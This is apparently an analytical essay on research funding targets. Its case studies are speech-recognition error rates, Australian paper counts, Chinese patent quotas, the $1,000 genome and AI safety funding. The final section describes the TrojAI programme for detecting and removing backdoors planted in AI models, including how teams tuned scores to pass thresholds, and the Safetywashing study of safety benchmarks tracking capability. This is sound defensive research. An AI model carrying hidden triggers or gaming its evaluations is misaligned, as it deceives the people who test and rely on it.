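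Some of the years spent refining the old method also helped the new systems. Seide, Li and Yu combined the older hybrid design, a new way of preparing deep networks for training, and "tied-state triphones", a technique from conventional systems that represents each sound in the context of its neighbours and lets similar cases share data.

Image recognition is a rough comparison. It had different funders and metrics but turned to deep networks at about the same time, after a striking result in a 2012 competition. This suggests a common cause, such as computing power. The comparison does not rule out an effect of metrics in general, because image recognition researchers were also trying to improve benchmark scores.

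On this evidence, targeting word error rate probably delayed neural networks by a few years at most. Patient funding might have produced deep networks soon after suitable processors appeared, perhaps two or three years before 2011. It is harder to say whether more support in the 1990s would have led to better training methods for the smaller networks of the time. DARPA did fund neural network research, but apparently as a side project. The share of its speech budget spent on this research would be a better measure of its support than the fact that it funded a project.

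Once neural networks outperformed the older methods, the shared metric almost certainly sped up their adoption. Laboratories that had spent decades on Gaussian mixtures could run the new method on familiar recordings and compare the results with their own. An improvement of a third was far larger than the gains they were used to, and they could see it without accepting a new theory of speech. Networks now benefited from the same rule that had counted against them when they scored worse. Companies with voice products would have wanted the technology anyway, but without common tests they would have had more trouble checking rivals' claims.

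Word error rate still does not account for meaning, although its bias against new methods has ended. In *WER is Unaware* (2025), clinicians compared automatic transcripts of doctor-patient conversations with what the speakers had said and judged how much the mistakes mattered for care. Word error rate correlated poorly with their judgements.

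## Paper and patent counts as funding targets in Australia and China

From the 1990s, governments in Australia and China rewarded the volume of research, measured in published papers and patent applications. These counts cover research output in general and don't specify a technical goal such as a price or an energy yield. Australia set no level to reach and paid universities for each paper. These cases therefore reveal less about how a target steers a mission, but they allow statistical tests that a single mission such as the National Ignition Campaign does not. The Chinese data cover 26 million patent applications. Researchers can compare people who faced the incentive with people who did not, and the months just before a deadline with other months.

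A rise in the number of papers or patents is real if researchers have produced more findings or inventions of about the usual value, and gaming if they have divided the same work into more pieces or filed applications that nobody would have thought worth filing without the reward. Some changes are harder to classify. A company that files in December instead of January raises this year's total and lowers next year's. A sound but minor paper adds something to knowledge, even if the money would have done more good elsewhere.

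### Australia's payment for each paper

The Australian government earmarked about 5 percent of each university's block grant for research and research training. From the early 1990s it divided this money by a formula, at first based only on outside research income. In 1995 it added publications and postgraduate students to the formula. In the largest scheme in 1996, publications had a weight of 12.5 percent and income had a weight of 82.5 percent.

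Linda Butler calculated in *What Happens When Funding Is Linked to Publication Counts?* (2004) that an article earned a university A$761 in 1996 and A$3,307 in 2002, after the government had greatly increased the funds it distributed by formula. A book counted as five articles. All peer-reviewed journals counted equally, so a paper in *Nature* earned no more than one in an obscure journal. Many universities passed the money on to the departments or individuals who had earned it, according to Butler's *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas* (2003).

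The formula divided a fixed sum among universities, so a university could earn more only by increasing its output faster than the others. If every university had doubled its output, the funding per paper would have halved and no university would have received more.

For her 2003 study, updated in her 2004 chapter, Butler used the Science Citation Index, a database of papers and the references between them. She sorted its journals into four equal groups by how often other papers cited their articles, then tracked what share of each group's papers came from Australian universities.

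| Journals, by average citations per paper | Change in universities' share, 1981–85 to 1988–92 | Change in universities' share, 1989–93 to 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | −2% | +28% |
| Second quarter | −8% | +15% |
| Third quarter | +22% | +55% |
| Bottom quarter | −4% | +100% |

She checked several other explanations. New universities accounted for less than a third of the extra output, and staff numbers had grown no faster than before. Hospitals, government agencies and the national research organisation CSIRO, none of which received money under the formula, showed no similar turning point. Within the universities, output rose in every field. Spain had paid researchers bonuses since 1989 for publishing in prestigious journals, and its output also rose above the long-term trend.

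This is fairly strong evidence that the formula increased the number of indexed papers, though some of the increase may not have been new research. Auditors accepted any journal in the index as peer-reviewed, while universities had to prove that other journals qualified. Academics therefore had a reason to send indexed journals articles that they might once have published elsewhere, which would have raised the number of indexed papers without any additional research.

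The evidence that quality suffered is weaker. The universities' share of papers in the bottom quarter of journals doubled, but most of the extra papers did not necessarily appear there, because the percentages started from different levels. Their share of papers in the most-cited journals also rose, which some people called good news when Butler released the data. She replied that the government had meant to reward quality, which a count of papers does not measure. That is a good objection to the formula, but it does not show that the extra papers were worthless.

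The government shared her concern. A ministerial discussion paper in 1999 said the count had probably increased volume "at the expense of quality" and proposed to drop it. The universities' representative body objected, and the government kept the measure. More than half of the universities, especially small ones, received more than the formula's nominal 10 percent of their money through publications, and one received more than 40 percent. Central Queensland University complained that it spent more on collecting and verifying the figures than it earned from them, but most institutions wanted to keep the collection.

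### The dispute over Australia's citations

Butler reported in *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* that Australia's share of indexed papers had risen 25 percent in a decade, while its citation impact, which reflects how often other researchers cite its work, fell behind other countries'. Australia dropped from sixth place in 1988 to tenth by 1993 in a citation impact ranking of 11 wealthy countries.

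The formula could not have caused Australia's original fall, because publications entered it only in 1995, two years after Australia had reached tenth place. Lab Online's *The performance of Australian science*, an account of an earlier report by Butler, dates the loss to the second half of the 1980s. The formula could still have prevented a recovery, since citations rose in line with publications during the 1990s without regaining the lost ground.

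*When social scientists disagree* (Martin, 2017), a comment on the dispute, quotes Butler as blaming an "increased culture of evaluation" as well as funding based on publication counts. Such a culture could have affected researchers before 1995, though it is much harder to date and test than a change in the funding formula.

Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, repeated the analysis with longer time series and rejected her conclusion. They found that Australia had increased its share of the world's papers and improved the quality of its research after it introduced evaluation and performance-based funding. They also struggled to find a decline in impact when they reconstructed her original data. They concluded that any effect of such funding on quality was positive.

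Some of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. Butler's study of journal groups examined where universities published, while van den Besselaar and colleagues examined the impact of Australian research as a whole. Both could be right if the universities published many more minor papers while the country's best work also improved. "Impact" can also mean either average or total citations. If a country publishes 100 papers with an average of 10 citations each, then adds 50 with an average of 4, its average falls from 10 to 8, but its total rises from 1,000 to 1,200. Van den Besselaar and colleagues claim that Australia improved on both measures, so this distinction does not settle the dispute.

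Neither side can observe what would have happened in Australia without the formula, so an improvement after 1995 could have come from better researchers, more international collaboration or a recovery that was already under way. A better test would follow citations to university papers year by year and compare them with citations to papers from Australian hospitals and government laboratories, which the formula did not cover. On the present evidence, the payment per paper probably increased output, and nobody has shown convincingly that it reduced quality.

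### Patent targets in Chinese plans

China had more explicit targets. In 2001 the national patent office set a goal of 14 percent annual growth in patenting. *Year-End Rush and Career Tournament* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports that most provinces adopted their own targets around 2005 and 2006, typically for growth of 10 to 15 percent a year. Some provinces used other units, such as more than 10,000 applications a year in Henan and more than 9.8 per 10,000 people in Guangdong.

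Local officials had personal reasons to meet these targets. Lei, Sun and Wright found in *Are Chinese Patent Applications Politically Driven?* that Liaoning province had assessed its city governments partly on patent quotas since at least 2002. On 25 November 2011, Guangxi announced that it expected 25 percent growth for the year and would assess its cities the following January, which left them about five weeks to raise their totals before the year ended.

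Chinese officials can increase patent filings by putting pressure on companies and paying for applications. Shanghai introduced the first subsidy in 1999, and almost every province had one by about 2003. Most subsidies covered the application fee, and some added a prize for granted patents. Managing IP's *Why patenting targets won't help China innovate* reported that the patent office received more than 1.6 million applications in 2011 and that officials wanted 2 million by 2015.

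### The surge at the end of the year

An invention can be ready in any month, but a patent application counts towards a year's target only if it arrives by 31 December. A surge in applications just before that date may therefore be a sign that applicants are filing to meet the target. It may also have other causes, since companies like to finish pending work before the holidays and fewer people file during the Chinese New Year.

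To account for the ordinary year-end effect, Lei and colleagues compared Chinese applicants with foreigners who filed directly at the same office. The foreigners faced much the same local calendar but no Chinese political target. If, for example, Chinese applicants file 100 patents in a normal month and 130 in December, while foreign applicants file 100 and 103, the ordinary year-end effect is 3 percent, which leaves a difference of about 26 percent to explain. That was roughly the average December gap they found in data on invention patents from 1986 to 2007. Companies had a clear December peak from the early years of the data, while individuals showed one only after about 2000. Officials could pressure companies more easily, but subsidies also gave individuals a reason to file.

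The best-known study of the surge is *Government targets, end-of-year patenting rush and innovative performance in China*, which Sun, Lei and three colleagues published in Nature Biotechnology in 2021. They concluded that official goals had "induced Chinese applicants to game the system". Co-author Mark Cohen summarized the study in China IPR's *The End-of-Year Patenting Rush and Innovation in China* (2021). Patents filed near the end of the year were cited less often by later patents than those filed in other months, and this gap widened after 2000.

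Chen and colleagues found the same surge in data on 358 cities from 1985 to 2019. On average, a city filed 21.8 percent of its yearly applications in November and December, compared with 16.7 percent if filings had been spread evenly. Growth during the year explains only part of the difference. The average city's filings grew by about 30 percent a year, and steady growth at that rate would have raised the share to about 18.5 percent.

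Several other tests help to show what kind of applications made up the surge.

| Test | Result expected from gaming | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Later citations | Fewer for patents filed at the end of the year | Fewer, over both three and five years (Chen and colleagues) |
| Share of applications granted | Lower, if companies file things that are not really inventions | No lower in December (Lei and colleagues) |
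| Inventors named on several applications from one company in the same month | More, if companies split inventions | More in December, with no rise in inventors per application (Lei and colleagues) |
| Use of patent agencies | Higher, if officials arrange filings through them | Highest in December, when agencies' patents were also cited less than others (Chen and colleagues) |

Splitting inventions could explain why the patents were granted at a normal rate but cited little. Each part might still be new enough for an examiner to grant a patent, but later inventors would have less reason to cite it. Lei and colleagues thought splitting was the most likely explanation. Chen and colleagues thought companies were applying for patents on weak inventions they would otherwise have left unpatented, and companies may have done both.

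The findings also differ on whether applicants brought filings forward. In the earlier data, domestic filings in the first quarter weakened as the December peak grew, which suggests that companies were filing applications a few weeks earlier than they otherwise would have. But Chen and colleagues found that cities with a larger year-end surge did not have a noticeably slower start to the next year.

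The surge is good evidence of gaming, but it measures only gaming close to the deadline. A December that is 26 percent above normal adds only about 2 percent to a year's applications. Companies that split inventions throughout the year would not show up in this test. The surge also does not explain why Chinese patenting grew so quickly. Based on the monthly growth rates that Lei and colleagues report, domestic filings grew by about 12 percent a year before 2000 and 31 percent afterwards, while growth in foreign filings slowed slightly. Targets and subsidies may have caused much of this acceleration, but Chinese industry was also expanding and had more inventions to protect.

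### Targets or rivalry between cities

Chen and colleagues argue that the targets made the year-end surge worse but were not its main cause. Chinese officials compete for promotion with others of the same rank in the same province. A city that files many patents early in the year may provoke its rivals to catch up. Rivals don't have time to respond to patents filed at the end of the year, so officials have a reason to save their greatest effort for November and December. Cities that are behind have the most reason to rush.

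China's year-end surge in patent applications began before the national target of 2001. South Korea also has a year-end surge, although it has no national target for patent growth. In China, cities in the bottom fifth of their provincial rankings in September filed a larger share of their applications at the end of the year than cities in the top fifth, by about 4.7 percentage points. The ranking still mattered among cities whose filings had already grown by more than 20 percent, a rate that Chen and colleagues assumed would satisfy any target.

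One weakness in Chen and colleagues' evidence on rankings is that some targets were higher than 20 percent. Guangxi's was 25 percent, and Lei and colleagues mention that Anhui asked its cities for increases of between 20 and 40 percent in 2012. Some cities that Chen and colleagues treated as safe may therefore still have been trying to meet a target.

The other weakness is how Chen and colleagues measured the rush. Suppose a city normally files 10 patents a month, so November and December account for 20 of 120, or 17 percent. If it files only 60 by the end of September one year, then returns to 10 a month, the share rises to 20 of 90, or 22 percent. The city ranks lower in September and appears to have rushed, although it filed at its normal rate at the end of the year. Chen and colleagues thought their measures were unlikely to be correlated in this way, but the arithmetic suggests that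 their results overstate the effect of rank.

The surge before 2001 does not have this problem, and it makes targets a poor explanation for the whole pattern. But the difference between high- and low-ranked cities grew after 2005, and Sun and colleagues found that the surge grew after 2001, which fits the view that targets intensified it. If rivalry is the main cause, removing the official target will change little as long as superiors still compare cities by their patents. Australia's universities were in a similar position because they competed for a fixed sum and had no set level at which they could stop.

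### Replacing the count

China has tried several times to reward quality instead. Its patent strategy for 2011 to 2020 emphasized the number of invention patents held per million people, which excludes failed applications. Chen and colleagues found that officials still judged performance by applications. An invention patent takes an average of 966 days to be granted, and it may take years longer to find out whether anyone uses it, by which time an official may have moved to another post.

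On 27 January 2021 China decided to stop subsidizing patent applications. The patent office also expected fewer applications. SLW's *China Releases Patent Office Budget Indicating Expected Potential Decline* reported a goal of at least 3 million applications for inventions and utility models in 2021, but only 6 million for 2021 to 2023 combined. A utility model protects a product's shape or structure and requires less originality than an invention patent.

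China's five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 set a new target of raising "high-value" invention patents from 6.3 per 10,000 people in 2020 to 12 in 2025. According to Mathys & Squire (2022), a patent can qualify by winning a national award or by serving as security for a sufficiently large loan. These conditions are harder to meet than filing a form, but officials who need more high-value patents could still encourage companies and banks to arrange such loans. The target required growth of almost 14 percent a year, about the same rate as the 2001 goal, so the pressure to produce more each year remained.

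China also changed its rewards for papers. In February 2020, the education and science ministries told universities and research institutes to stop paying cash bonuses for individual papers in indexed journals and to judge researchers by a few representative works. But if hiring and promotion committees continue to count papers, researchers will still have a reason to publish as many as they can, just as cities could keep competing on patents after a patent target ends.

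According to the National Law Review, China's patent office investigated 597,000 irregular applications in 2024, or about 10 percent of all filings if the figure covers every type of patent. Suspicious filing therefore continued after the central government turned against patent subsidies. It is unclear whether the problem was growing, because stricter inspectors also find more irregular applications.

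China IP Law Update's *China 2025 Patent Filing Trends* reports that utility model applications fell 16.8 percent in 2025, while invention applications rose 5.4 percent. Invention applications from within China were 32 percent higher than in 2020. Companies may have stopped filing weak utility models and concentrated on better inventions. But only invention patents count towards the high-value target, so some companies may have filed weak ideas as inventions instead. The totals are consistent with both explanations.

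Weighting counts by quality may not reliably solve the problem either. Norway gives more credit for publications in better outlets, and a comparison with Australia concluded that Norway's formula had worked better. *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?*, a reply in the same journal, argues that the comparison's own evidence contradicts this conclusion.

Guan, a legal scholar, describes a choice for China between reducing official incentives and keeping them with stricter quality controls. Ending subsidies follows the first approach, and the target for high-value patents follows the second. The city data end in 2019, before both changes, but repeating the year-end test on later data could help show whether either has worked. If the reforms reduced gaming, the December surge among Chinese applicants should have shrunk since 2021 compared with the surge among foreign applicants, and the citation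 gap should have narrowed. If high-value patents now bunch before the annual assessment, and later inventors cite them less than those from other months, officials and companies have probably learned to game the new measure too.

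## The thousand-dollar genome

DNA sequencing is the best-known case of a cost target that seems to have worked. Sequencing a genome means reading the order of its bases, the chemical units of DNA, which come in four types. A human genome has about 3 billion bases. In February 2004 the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), part of the American National Institutes of Health (NIH), began a programme to cut the cost of sequencing a human genome from tens of millions of dollars to $1,000, and laboratories can now do it for less than that.

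Jeffery Schloss, who directed the programme, writes in *Genome Technology Development Grants for the Human Genome Project and Beyond* that it has a reputation for great success. He is not a neutral judge, but the price of sequencing a genome did fall. However, the cheap genomes lacked part of what NHGRI had asked for, and the machines that lowered the price would probably have appeared without the programme.

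### Two targets and a quality standard

NHGRI issued two calls for proposals on the same day. NIH's *Near-Term Technology Development for Genome Sequencing* (2004) put the existing cost of a genome at $10 million to $50 million and sought to reduce it to $100,000 in about five years. NIH's *Revolutionary Genome Sequencing Technologies* (2004) sought a $1,000 genome in about ten years.

The institute expected the two goals to need different technologies. For the nearer goal, it envisioned machines that copy many pieces of DNA at once and detect each base as the copy grows. Laboratories could already do this, but only for short pieces. It thought the $1,000 goal would need years of basic research. The most familiar candidate was nanopore sequencing, in which a long strand of DNA passes through a tiny hole and a sensor identifies the bases from an electrical signal.

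Both calls specified the genome's quality as well as its price. The genome had to be at least as good as the draft mouse genome published in December 2002. Half of that draft lay in unbroken stretches of at least 24,800 bases, which the researchers had linked across gaps into much longer pieces. Applicants also had to aim for no more than one error per 10,000 bases. To rule out an obvious way of gaming the target, NIH refused proposals that would meet the price by sequencing only selected regions, such as the genes.

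NIH made one large exception to the standard. Its ultimate goal was *de novo* assembly, putting a genome together without an existing one as a guide. But it also accepted proposals for re-sequencing, in which a machine reads fragments of a person's DNA and software matches them to an existing reference genome. Re-sequencing would be useful for studying disease and would probably be ready sooner. These proposals had to meet the standard for accuracy but not the one for assembly.

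To enforce the remaining requirements, NHGRI negotiated numerical milestones with each team, made them a condition of the grant and asked for two progress reports a year. Teams also had to plan a final demonstration on a substantial amount of DNA, for example half a billion to a billion bases, at the target cost and quality. The funding calls show what applicants had to promise, but not how often the institute ended a grant because the sequence was poor.

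### Why short reads are cheap and what they miss

The Human Genome Project, the international effort that finished its reference sequence in 2003, used machines based on a method invented by Frederick Sanger. They sorted copies of a DNA fragment by size in a thin tube and produced a "read" of 500 to 1,000 bases. The newer machines fix huge numbers of fragments to a surface, add fluorescent bases and photograph the result. Each round of chemicals and photographs can extend millions of reads by one base, so the cost per base falls as more fragments fit on the surface. Machines made by the American company Illumina came to dominate the market, and their reads were only about 75 to 150 bases long.

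Short reads work well for finding a single changed base, because the rest of the read usually shows where it belongs. They fail when a repeated stretch is longer than the read. Suppose that the same 5,000-base sequence, R, occurs three times on a chromosome, separated by unique sequences B and C:

A – R – B – R – C – R – D

If B and C swap places, the order becomes A – R – C – R – B – R – D. Every 150-base read from one arrangement could also have come from the other, because both contain the same sequences and the same junctions. Reading each base 300 times instead of 30 would not help. A single 6,000-base read that began in A and crossed the whole of R would show whether B or C came next.

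The swap in this example is a rearrangement, which can cause disease. NIH had explained the difficulty in its 2004 call, so it knew what short reads would miss before companies had sold many short-read sequencers.

### What the official price includes

Since 2001, NHGRI has published the cost of sequencing at the large centres it funds. The figures come from Wetterstrand and LoTempio's *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*. Coverage is the average number of times the machine reads each base.

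| Date | Coverage assumed | Cost per genome |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | 6-fold | $95.3 million |
| January 2004 | 6-fold | $28.8 million |
| October 2007 | 6-fold | $7.1 million |
| April 2008 | 30-fold | $1.35 million |
| October 2009 | 30-fold | $70,000 |
| January 2014 | 30-fold | $4,000 |
| November 2019 | 30-fold | $989 |
| May 2022 | 30-fold | $562 |

The cost per genome, like the cost of cellulosic ethanol, is a calculated figure. NHGRI multiplied its centres' spending per million bases, on whatever organism they were sequencing, by 3,000 and by the coverage. When the centres switched to short reads, the cost per million bases fell 26-fold between October 2007 and April 2008, but the cost per genome fell only about fivefold because the institute now assumed 30-fold coverage. The adjustment was fair for shorter reads, although extra coverage cannot resolve long repeats.

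From January 2008, the series included only the cost of re-sequencing, according to NHGRI's *Cost Categories*. The assembly standard therefore no longer applied to the number most people used to judge progress. Wetterstrand and LoTempio wrote, "The $1000 genome is really the $1000 alignment." The cheap genomes also depended on the expensive reference from the Human Genome Project, whose cost the series does not include.

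The price covers staff, chemicals, overheads and machines, with the cost of the machines spread over three years. It leaves out quality control, matching the reads to the reference genome, identifying variants and interpreting them. Interpreting a patient's variants can require specialists and genetic counselling, as *Host genomics in diagnosing inborn errors of immunity* describes for a programme at NIH's hospital. Medical work may also need more sequencing. Coverage in cancer studies can exceed 90-fold, which would have cost about $1,700 at the May 2022 price.

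By this measure, the programme reached $100,000 between July and October 2009, a few months late. Illumina claimed to have met the $1,000 target in January 2014 with a set of machines that cost $10 million, but Bio-IT World's *2014's Turning Points in Genomics* (2015) estimated that electricity and technicians' pay would almost certainly push the cost above $1,000. Most early buyers were also struggling to find enough samples. NHGRI's own figure was still about $4,000. The 2014 claim was therefore inflated, though NHGRI's figure did fall below $1,000 in 2019.

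Wetterstrand and LoTempio's figures end in May 2022, so they include no comparable price for 2025 or 2026. In February 2025 the American company Ultima Genomics advertised an $80 genome. Advertised prices tend to leave out the cost of staff and equipment, so the drop from $562 to $80 overstates the saving.

### Long reads and the missing sequence

Nanopore sequencing began before the price target. David Deamer and Daniel Branton had the idea in 1989 and received an NHGRI grant in 1995, under an open-ended call for new methods. In 1996 they published the first proof that it could work. The $1,000 programme then continued the funding, and in 2008 NHGRI awarded Branton's group at Harvard $6.5 million over four years. In 2011 there were still no devices, and NHGRI expected the first ones by 2014.

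For most of the programme, this money had no effect on the official price, which after 2008 was based almost entirely on short-read machines. Schloss dates the first commercial nanopore sequencer to 2015. Its British maker, Oxford Nanopore Technologies, received no direct NHGRI funding but licensed inventions from many of the institute's grantees. NIH (2018) describes a human genome that researchers sequenced and assembled with pocket-sized nanopore devices.

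The other main long-read technology, from Pacific Biosciences, reached the market in 2011. It records a single enzyme copying a single strand of DNA inside a tiny well. The company first received a small business grant through a federal nanotechnology call and later received money from the $1,000 programme.

These machines could read DNA that the Human Genome Project had left out. The project's 2003 sequence had 2.85 billion bases, according to *Genomics and multiomics in the age of precision medicine*. *Personalised Medicine* gives its coverage as about 99 percent, but that figure refers only to euchromatin, the loosely packed DNA that contains most genes. Much of the remaining DNA was highly repetitive, including the centromeres, where the two halves of a dividing chromosome stay joined.

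In 2022 the international Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium published the first complete human genome, with about 3.05 billion bases. It lacked only the Y chromosome, which was absent from the cells the consortium used. The consortium estimated that about 8 percent of the genome had been missing until then. It built most of the sequence from very accurate Pacific Biosciences reads of around 20,000 bases and used nanopore reads of more than 100,000 bases to cross the longest repeats.

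This gap existed before 2004, so the price target did not create it. Cheap short reads may have reduced the commercial pressure to close it, since most customers wanted many genomes to study disease. But the long-read machines of the early 2010s were new and made many more errors than short-read machines, so a different target probably would not have produced a complete genome much sooner.

### Whether the price would have fallen anyway

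The timing is evidence against crediting the programme with most of the fall in sequencing prices. The price halved about every 16 months between September 2001 and January 2004, then about every 22 months until October 2007. It fell a hundredfold in the next two years, when the centres changed machines.

NIH had expected the old method to reach its limit at about $5 million per genome, so a new technology was necessary. But *Cultivating DNA Sequencing Technology After the Human Genome Project* (Schloss, Gibbs and colleagues, 2020) describes alternatives, based on older ideas, that researchers and companies were already working on when the project ended in 2003. NHGRI's *$1,000 Genome Program* lists the first awards in October 2004. The company 454 Life Sciences introduced its machine in 2005, and the method that Illumina later sold, which came from two chemists at Cambridge University, followed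 in 2006, according to *Gene editing in the context of an increasingly complex genome*. The grants made in late 2004 came too late to be the origin of either technology, though they could have helped later versions.

Schloss says the programme helped fund versions of virtually all the current commercial technologies. That doesn't show how much of the development the grants paid for, so their effect could have been large or small. NHGRI may have been more important as a customer than as a funder. Its three large sequencing centres had a combined budget of $123 million in 2008, while the institute had planned to spend about $8 million on the first year of grants for the $100,000 goal. With buyers that large, a company able to make sequencing much cheaper would have had good reason to do so even if no agency had set a target price.

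### What limited the damage

The separate funding call for the $1,000 genome probably did the most to protect long-read sequencing. Schloss observes that a sequencing centre that reports its output several times a year may have little enthusiasm for a method that needs years to prove itself. NHGRI's technology grants also went to other teams, so nanopore projects did not have to compete with the best short-read machines of the day. In one round, nine grants went to the $1,000 goal and two to the $100,000 goal, according to Technology Networks. Four of the eight grants in the final round, in 2014, involved nanopores, according to Fierce Biotech, even though short reads had by then brought the price close to the target. The American solar office, by contrast, cut the share of its budget for core technology as ordinary panels approached their target price.

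Even so, both long-read technologies received their first federal grants from calls that named no price per genome. The $1,000 programme then kept them going. A funder that copied only the two price targets would leave out the less restrictive funding that got these technologies started.

The institute also spread its money widely. It told applicants it would fund as many promising projects as possible and might award less than they asked for. One team received about $2.2 million to shrink Sanger's method onto the tip of a microscope probe, according to NHGRI's *New Grants Bolster Efforts to Generate Faster and Cheaper Tools* (2007). Of the 67 lead investigators who won awards between 2004 and 2013, 35 had no previous NIH research grant. Once some short-read machines were on or near the market, NIH required new applicants for the $100,000 goal to show a clear advantage over them. This rule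 discouraged researchers from using public money to make small improvements to products companies were already developing.

Sequencing centres provided another safeguard by buying machines early and reporting weaknesses to the manufacturers. They could run a new machine on DNA with a known sequence and count the mistakes, whereas nobody can tell within weeks whether a solar panel will last 30 years. But the centres' main tests counted mismatches in reads that aligned to the reference. A read from a region missing from the reference would have no matching sequence to align to, so these tests could not show that the region was missing.

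The written quality standard was the weakest of the four safeguards. It excluded partial genomes, and it kept assembly as an official goal, which gave the institute a reason to continue funding long reads after short reads had become cheap. But re-sequencing projects never had to meet the assembly requirement, and the published price did not reflect it after 2007. NHGRI could have published the cost of a newly assembled genome alongside the cost of re-sequencing one. Wetterstrand and LoTempio note that long-read data still cost more than $1,000 per genome when short-read data had fallen below that price, so a second series would have shown that the original goal had not yet been met.

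## Benchmarks and spending shares as targets in AI safety funding

Sequencing centres could test a new machine on DNA whose sequence they already knew. AI safety researchers have no equivalent test, because no AI system's true level of safety is known, so they often rely on benchmark scores. But the field's main funders seldom make such a score the goal of a research programme.

### What funders ask for

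Open Philanthropy, an American philanthropic funder renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, offered about $40 million for 21 areas of technical safety research. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) closed in April 2025. Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropy, set out its priorities for 2026 in *The Science of Trustworthy AI*. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds mathematical methods for proving that software and control systems are safe. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* gives the ARIA programme's revised aims as of May 2026.

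In the United States, DARPA and the National Science Foundation want university teams to work on the 15 challenges in DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026). AI companies and philanthropies finance the smaller AI Safety Fund. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that together received more than $5 million.

| Funder | Example of an open question | Example of a measurement tool | Numeric threshold |
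|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | When do models trick the people who rate them? | Benchmarks for methods that explain a model's inner workings | No headline score |
| Schmidt Sciences | Why do models learn goals that nobody intended? | Tests that predict behaviour in real use | No headline score |
| ARIA | What kinds of system can researchers model and verify? | Software for writing and checking proofs | No headline score, but applications should be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year |
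| AI Forge | How can operators trace why an AI agent acted as it did? | Benchmarks for resistance to attack | No headline score |
| Frontier Model Forum | How do sanctions affect groups of AI agents? | Tests of biological and cyber risk | No headline score |

Some of the conditions are demanding even though they set no numerical target. For research on making a model forget dangerous information, Open Philanthropy (2025) wanted applicants to judge a method by whether an attacker with full access to the model could recover the erased information. Ideally, the attacker would also start with some of the erased facts and try to retrieve the rest.

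Having no target score also makes it easier to change course. ARIA had set aside £18 million for training AI models, but AI progressed faster than expected, so it moved the money to tools for proof and verification. SunShot's officials had less freedom when silicon panels became cheap, because they still had a price to reach. Without a target score, however, outsiders will find it harder to say whether ARIA's programme has succeeded.

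These funders do spend heavily on measurement. Judging by their titles, about six of the Frontier Model Forum's 11 projects measure something, such as the risk that AI agents pose to computer security. Three of the AI Forge challenges concern evaluation, and DARPA says it will judge the programme's success partly by whether it produces credible benchmarks. Once a benchmark exists, developers can compete on it and other funders can turn it into a target, even though paying for it does not commit anyone to reaching a particular score.

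### TrojAI's pass marks

TrojAI, an American programme that the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) started in 2020, did set thresholds. It paid teams to detect trojans, which are hidden behaviours that someone has deliberately built into an AI model. A trojaned model might read road signs correctly except when one carries a certain sticker. NIST evaluated the teams' detectors in rounds. Each detector examined a set of models, roughly half of them trojaned, and estimated the probability that each model contained a trojan.

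According to NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020), a detector passed the first round if its cross-entropy loss was below 0.3465. A detector's loss on each model is −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the correct answer, and its score is the average over all models. A detector that always answers 50 percent scores 0.693, so the threshold was half the loss from guessing.

This metric penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Suppose a detector classifies 92 of 100 models correctly and is always 99.9 percent confident. Its loss is 0.55, so it fails. If its developers cap its confidence at 92 percent, its loss falls to 0.28 and it passes, even though none of its yes-or-no verdicts change.

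*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes teams doing much the same thing. They spent significant time adjusting their probabilities and quickly learned to cap them. This was only partly gaming, since accurate probabilities help whoever has to act on a warning. But the programme mainly wanted better detection, so it later switched to a metric that depends only on how a detector ranks the models. Adjusting the probabilities without changing their order does not affect that metric.

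TrojAI guarded well against teams tuning their detectors to the test models. NIST kept those models on its own computers, but teams could submit a new detector about every 12 hours and might gradually have learned what worked on them, so NIST also kept a second, held-out set of models. Five entries from four teams passed the first round, and three of them also passed on the held-out models. The other two missed by less than their margin of error. In a later round, Reese and colleagues found that detectors did about as well on the held-out models as on the test models, so the teams did not seem to have exploited their repeated submissions.

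The detectors were still narrow. Some that did well in the third round did poorly on models from the second and fourth, although all three rounds used image classifiers. One team's entries became more general over time, but others worked mainly on the round they were built for. NIST warned on its leaderboard site that the reported losses indicated performance only on the specific dataset.

The pass mark may also have encouraged some exploration. After passing a round, teams tended to submit more experimental detectors, many of which scored worse. They could risk lower scores because they had already met the threshold, whereas speech researchers always had a lower error rate to aim for.

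When the programme turned to removing trojans, it used a metric called fidelity, which multiplied the proportional reduction in the trojan's success rate by the share of normal performance that the model kept. In a round on language models, one entry reduced the average success rate to about 40 percent, the lowest of any entry listed. But its treated models scored only 25 percent on a general knowledge test with four possible answers per question, which is no better than guessing. Its fidelity was 0.30, while the best entry scored 0.52 even though the trojans in its models still worked 66 percent of the time. If the programme had measured only the trojans' success rate, it would have ranked the entry with 40 percent first.

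Reese and colleagues consider complete removal of trojans an unsolved problem and say that large language models have made traditional detection methods obsolete. Passing the early rounds therefore did not mean that the problem was nearly solved. The thresholds were probably not the main reason for this. While the programme was running, the field moved from small image classifiers to language models with billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour), and a programme without thresholds would have faced the same change. Language models also allow far more possible triggers, including abstract topics.

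### Paying for progress that would have come anyway

More powerful AI models score better on many safety benchmarks, although they made trojans harder to detect. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely such benchmarks follow general capability.

The researchers rescaled models' results on 12 benchmarks of general ability, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, so that each benchmark had the same average and spread. Each model's capability score was the first principal component of these results, which is the weighted sum that varies most from model to model. Among 26 chat models, this score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the results. For each safety benchmark, the researchers then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on that benchmark and their ranking by capability score. A correlation of 100 percent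 means the order is identical, and zero means the rankings are unrelated.

Scores on alignment benchmarks, which measure how well a system does what people want, correlated closely with capability. The correlation was 78.7 percent for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 multi-part questions, and 62.1 percent for Chatbot Arena, in which users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 81.5 percent between the mathematics sections of the two main American college admission tests. Scores on both benchmarks correlated about as closely with the computing power used in training as with capability, so a developer could probably have improved its scores by training a larger model.

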